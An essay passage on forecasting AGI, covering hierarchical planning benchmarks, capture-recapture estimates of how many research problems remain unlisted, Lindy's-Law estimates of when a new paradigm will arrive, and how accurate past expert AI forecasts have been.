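- **Failing example.** The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge set simulated robots 50 household jobs, such as tidying a room. Its organisers supplied 10,000 human demonstrations that lasted 1,200 hours in total, or about seven minutes each. The winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished jobs.
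- **Acceptance test.** Researchers give the system jobs in an unfamiliar code base and in unfamiliar homes. Half the jobs take a skilled person an hour and half take 40 hours, and nobody supplies the stages. Partway through, the researchers change a requirement or move something the system needs. It passes if in both settings it completes at least 80% as many long jobs as skilled people do, and keeps any finished work that the change did not affect.
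- **Known partial methods.** ABSTRIPS (1974) planned the most important conditions first and the details later. Schmidhuber's subgoal network dates from 1990. The options framework of Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999) defines a high-level action by where it can start, how to carry it out and when to stop. Option-critic (2017) learned such actions automatically, but they often shrank to single steps or grew to cover the whole task. Google's SayCan (2022) had a language model propose steps for a robot, and a learned estimate of success ruled out those it could not perform.
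- **Dependence on other problems.** A planner needs a world model to predict the result of each stage. It needs continual learning to keep the useful stages it discovers, and enough reliability that small errors do not ruin a long plan.
- **Why more scale would not suffice.** In robotics, the lower levels of a plan are missing from the data that developers can easily collect. In software this reason is weak.

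The acceptance test includes two lengths of job for a reason. Suppose a system completes 94% of the one-hour jobs. If it simply did 40 such jobs in a row and could not recover from a failure, its chance of finishing would be

0.94⁴⁰ ≈ 8%

A much higher success rate on the 40-hour jobs would show that the system detects and corrects its mistakes. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, but agreeing on it beforehand prevents anyone from moving it after seeing the result.

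Evidence from software suggests that scale and better training have helped a lot. In March 2025 the research organisation METR estimated that the best model then available could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. Models have since completed much longer ones. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a working compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It had about 100,000 lines, cost about $20,000 and could build the core of the Linux operating system. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini wrote the harness and arranged the tests that the agents used to find what to fix, but the agents still had to divide a very large job into smaller ones.

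They could do so partly because programmers have already named the stages. A model is trained on thousands of descriptions of compilers, and in nearly all of them the compiler first splits the code into symbols and then works out its grammar. A model trained on these descriptions does not need to solve Russell's problem, which was how a machine could discover such high-level actions by itself.

Language gives a robot only the upper levels of a task. A model can state that making a bed includes pulling the sheet tight, but no book records the forces in each finger while someone does it. Russell estimated that earning a doctoral degree takes about a trillion muscle commands. Developers can record robots under human control, but this is slow and expensive. If a larger model trained on more of these recordings passed the robotic half of the test, the sixth line of the entry would be wrong and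 the problem would have needed only scale.

A robot can also fail for reasons unrelated to planning, such as dropping a cup. SayCan was scored separately on planning and execution. Of 101 kitchen instructions, it chose a suitable plan for 84% and successfully carried out 74%. The researchers running the acceptance test could also separate the two by having a person operate the robot's hands in some trials while the system chooses the steps. If the system then succeeded, the remaining problem would be dexterity, and hierarchical planning could come off the list.

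### Measuring an ability before understanding it

Bouchard objects to putting numbers on these problems so early. Someone who defined happiness as the number of smiles in a day would get precise figures and learn little about happiness. For now, Bouchard would rather read the research and judge progress qualitatively.

Some existing tests do have this fault. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning one point out of 100, for tasks such as fitting a 14-day trip to three cities around the available flights, and GPT-5 already has that point. If that score were the definition of planning, machines would have solved planning in 2025. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, has a similar problem. In one experiment, people chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and with another person, and they picked the model as the human 73% of the time, but few researchers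 concluded that AGI had arrived.

The format above reduces the danger by keeping the definition separate from the test. If a system passes the test but still cannot plan a house move, the definition stays the same and researchers need a better test. Researchers could use this as an excuse never to admit success, so the catalogue should keep the old test on record, with the date a system passed it and what it turned out to measure.

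Measurement can also come before understanding. People made thermometers long before anyone could explain what temperature was. When scientists marked mercury and alcohol thermometers evenly between the same two fixed points, the readings in between disagreed, and trying to find out which was right helped them work out what they were measuring. Tests of planning in software and in robotics now disagree in much the same way, which is a good reason to split the entry in two. A qualitative judgement might have found the same division, but it would be harder for a skeptic to check.

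## How to estimate what is missing and how long it would take

To turn a list of unsolved problems into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to estimate how soon each problem will be solved, how many problems the list omits, and how long a new paradigm would take if AGI needs one. A paradigm is the shared core method of a period of research, such as deep learning. Simple methods exist for all three estimates, but their results depend heavily on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

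### Forecasting one problem at a time

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* (2025), Bouchard suggests splitting AGI into research problems and asking people to forecast each one separately. Bouchard guesses that many people would then give later dates for AGI. The arithmetic often supports this. In the earlier example of six problems with a 70% chance each, the chance of solving all six was about 12% if they were independent, but 70% if one method solved them all.

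The individual estimates matter less than this correlation. If the six are independent, raising each from 70% to 80% raises the combined probability only from about 12% to 26%. A forecaster who refines all six but misjudges the correlation could still be wrong by a factor of nearly six.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because some problems may share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that somebody finds a much better way for machines to learn from experience. If so, each problem has a 95% chance of being solved by the date, and if not, 45%. Each problem's overall chance is still 70%, but the chance of solving all six is

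½ × 0.95⁶ + ½ × 0.45⁶ ≈ 37%

Bouchard's own descriptions in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) suggest some links of this kind. AlphaStar needed so many recorded human games partly because it struggled with hierarchical planning, so its weakness in planning also made it less data-efficient. Better prediction of video might help a model understand concepts, which would presumably help it generalize. Work on one problem can also slow progress on another, for example if a laboratory moves staff from the second to the first.

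Forecasters can allow for links between the problems by asking conditional questions. A forecaster might give continual learning a 70% chance, then data efficiency 80% if continual learning is solved, and the remaining four problems 85%, 90%, 95% and 95%, each assuming all the earlier ones are solved. Multiplying these gives a 39% chance that all six are solved. The questions are hard to answer well because a world in which researchers had already solved five of these problems would be very different from the present one.

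The same arithmetic applies to waiting times. If six independent problems each have a constant chance of being solved each year, with an average wait of ten years, the median wait is about seven years for a given problem and about 22 years for all six to be solved.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that AGI requires a solution to every problem on the list. Under OpenAI's economic definition, an agent with good enough notes might not need continual learning. Coding agents can likewise take the stages of a plan from human language instead of discovering them. If each of the six problems has only an even chance of being necessary, the probability that a given problem is both necessary and unsolved, and therefore blocks AGI, is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. The chance that none of the six blocks AGI is then 0.85⁶, or about 38%, even if they are independent. But if the list omits two necessary problems,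 also independent and each 70% likely to be solved, the original 12% falls to 6%.

### Estimating the problems nobody has listed

Biologists have a method for counting animals they cannot see. They catch some, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the population. With n₁ animals in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated population is

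N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is capture-recapture estimation. If biologists mark and release 40 deer, then later catch 30 and find that 10 of them are marked, they estimate a population of 120.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture in inspections of documents and code since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Two or more inspectors read the same document separately, and a defect that more than one of them finds counts as recaptured. The estimate of how many defects remain helps the team decide whether to inspect the document again. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review which found that inspections catch only 57% of defects on average.

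As an illustration only, two lists of open problems can stand in for two inspectors' reports. Bouchard's list has six items. Bouchard's post about Hassabis attributes five missing abilities to Hassabis, and an interview quoted in the post adds long-term memory and consistent performance, which makes seven. Both lists include continual learning, hierarchical planning and reliability, if reliability means the same as consistent performance. The estimated total is therefore 6 × 7 / 3 = 14 problems. Together the lists contain ten different problems, which leaves an estimated four that are on neither list.

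The table shows what happens when someone changes one decision about how to count.

| Decision | Estimated total | Named | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Merge Hassabis's long-term memory into continual learning | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Count world models and learning from video as the same problem | 10.5 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Count consistency and reliability as different problems | 21 | 11 | 10 |
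| Split planning into software and robotics on both lists | 14 | 11 | 3 |

These decisions are all defensible. Bouchard notes, for instance, that Hassabis sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and continual learning interchangeably. Biologists can count deer more easily because different observers agree on what counts as one deer.

The numbers are also very small. El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations favoured a version of the formula by Douglas Chapman, which corrects for bias in small samples:

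N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives 13 problems, with a standard error of about three, so a true total from 10 to 19 would be unsurprising. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) checked several such estimates against real inspections and found that they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors and tended to be too low.

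Lists that borrow from one another also make the estimate too low. If a writer copies four items from a list of six and adds two new ones, the formula gives 6 × 6 / 4 = 9, even if there are a hundred problems. Epidemiologists who estimate the number of cases of a disease from overlapping records have the same difficulty. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that the doctors who record a diagnosis in hospital data are often also responsible for reporting the case elsewhere, which leads to underestimates. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that it is impossible to test for such dependence with only two sources. There is good reason to suspect that the two AI lists are dependent, because Hassabis gave the interview about ten months before Bouchard's list appeared, and Bouchard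 chose which of Hassabis's remarks to present as missing abilities.

Even authors who never read each other's work tend to notice the same obvious problems. Suppose there are 20 problems, ten obvious and ten obscure, and each author has a 60% chance of listing each obvious one and a 5% chance of listing each obscure one. On average, each list would have 6.5 items and two lists would share 3.6, much like the real ones. The formula would then give about 12 problems instead of 20. This method also cannot count problems that nobody can yet state, because they cannot appear on any list.

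Another method estimates the chance that the next problem listed will be new, rather than the total number of problems. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) divides the number of defects that users have reported exactly once by the total number of reports. On average, the result slightly overstates the chance that the next report will reveal a new defect. The two AI lists have 13 entries in total, seven of which appear on only one list, so about 54% (7/13) of the entries on a third list might be new. This estimate is rough because an author does not list the same problem twice, but anyone can check it by asking a third researcher for a list.

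A count also doesn't show how important the problems are. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten defects in an obscure menu put fewer users at risk than one on the sign-in screen. Likewise, four unlisted AI problems might all be minor, or one of them might be decisive. One defect can also keep testers from finding another, just as AI's present failures can keep researchers from seeing later problems. This matters little to a software company deciding whether to release a program, since users can't reach the second defect without getting past the first, but AGI developers have to get past all of them.

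It might be simpler to ask the authors how complete they think their lists are. In *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) asked 30 engineers what share of a document's defects they had found. The median error was zero, so the group did not tend to guess too high or too low. But these engineers had finished code to inspect, and no finished AGI exists yet.

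A more serious attempt would involve asking several dozen researchers from different fields to list the problems independently, then having other people match the entries. Briand and colleagues recommend a formula that accounts for some defects being harder to find, which would help with obscure problems. It would still miss problems that nobody can state.

### How long a new paradigm might take

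Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) against some people's conclusion that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose a paradigm lasts L years in total and has lasted T years so far, and that today is equally likely to fall at any point in its life. The elapsed share T/L is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The paradigm lasts at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which means that T/L is no more than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

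P(at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

The transformer dates from 2017, so T is nine. The chance that it lasts at least nine more years is 9/18, or one half, so the median wait for a successor is nine years. The chance that it lasts at least three more years is 9/12, which leaves a one-in-four chance of a successor within three years. The chance that it lasts another 81 years is 10%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years for another advance of that size and a one-in-four chance of one within about five years.

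He concludes that even people who think AGI needs such an advance should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the need for a new paradigm as proof that AGI is far off, because they would have to be confident that the wait will be long. The exact percentages are much harder to defend.

The physicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in 1993. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that the usual derivation works only for someone who does not know the thing's age. Once the age is known, the forecast should depend on how long such things usually last. The formula gives a 90-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 180, which we reject because we know how long people live. Caves would use the formula only where there is no identifiable time scale.

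Alexander's dates illustrate the objection. He puts the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers, in 1967, 43 years before modern deep learning. In each year from 1968 to 2009, someone could have asked whether the older paradigm would last at least as long again. The answer would have been yes in the first 21 years and no in the last 21. That matches the rule's even odds, but a paradigm of any length would give the same split. In 2009, one year before the paradigm ended, the rule would have given a median of 42 more years.

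Knowledge of the subject can improve on Gott's rule. Caves gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917. In 1996 the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming instead that each of the roughly 30 teams was equally likely to win each year gave 26%. They won in 2005, though one win is little evidence for either estimate.

For AI, it is unclear which date to count from. Alexander also lists the use of human feedback to train chatbots (2022) and the reasoning models of 2024 as landmarks. The table shows what his rule gives for each starting point.

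| Most recent advance of the required size | Age in 2026 | One-in-four chance of another within | Even chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Training on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |

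So the forecast depends mostly on how large an advance AGI needs, which is the point in dispute.

The average rate of past advances does not help much, because there are so few of them. If only deep learning and the transformer count, there have been two new paradigms in the 59 years since 1967. At that constant rate, the chance of another within three years is about 10%. If we instead start in 2010 and count the transformer, human feedback and reasoning models, there have been three in 16 years, and the chance is 43%.

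Alexander thinks his rule probably overstates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI systems will increasingly help them. If research effort doubles every three years, and the rule applies to total effort since 2017 rather than to years, the median wait falls from nine years to less than three. But new ideas may also get harder to find as a field grows. Alexander says the two effects roughly cancel out in most fields, so advances arrive at a fairly steady rate. Most of the new effort in AI may also be going into scaling, in which case the search for a new paradigm has grown more slowly than the field.

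He adds that laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try out proposals they "already have lying around". That is plausible if the necessary method has already been published, but those proposals may all fail if the decisive problem is unidentified. His claim about scaling also fits poorly with the waiting-time argument, because it implies that when the next paradigm arrives depends less on the transformer's age than on when scaling stops working.

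A new method would also take time to develop. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centres now exist. A successor could take less time to develop if it ran well on the chips already in them.

AGI may need more than one new paradigm. If it needs two, and each independently follows Alexander's nine-year rule, the chance that both arrive within three years is one in 16, and the median wait for both is about 22 years. As with Bouchard's six problems, the wait would be shorter if one discovery led to the other.

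### How well experts have forecast AI

All these estimates depend partly on judgement, so the accuracy of past judgements matters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict developments in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, on which the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

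Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters did so more, despite their good general forecasting records. Language models scored much higher than expected on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), academic knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long passages (QuALITY).

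Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' forecasts also moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. They add that the wording of the question alone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Because the median can change this much within a year or with different wording, it is a poor guide to any particular date.

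Experts have also been too optimistic. In the 1950s, the founders of the field set themselves a similarly ambitious goal for one summer. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be doing 90% of coding by September, which Bouchard says did not happen even at Amodei's own company, Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged that May, so Amodei seems to have predicted the right trend but set the date too early.

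Bouchard thinks nobody has ever correctly predicted anything like the arrival of AGI, except perhaps by luck. The tournament does not contradict this, because it covered only three years and its AI questions included scores on existing tests. Its results are a reason to expect faster progress on named problems with a clear test, but they give little guidance on problems nobody has stated.

They also bear on whether progress on different problems is correlated. Models beat the forecasts on mathematics, general knowledge and reading long passages, which look like separate abilities. Anyone who treated the three as independent would have thought that unlikely. The same methods improved all of them, and the same could happen with the problems on Bouchard's list.

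Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show whose judgement to trust. Forecasting each problem separately would help, even if nobody multiplied the probabilities together. For example, a prediction that a system will pass an agreed planning test by 2029 can be checked in 2029, whether or not AGI has arrived.
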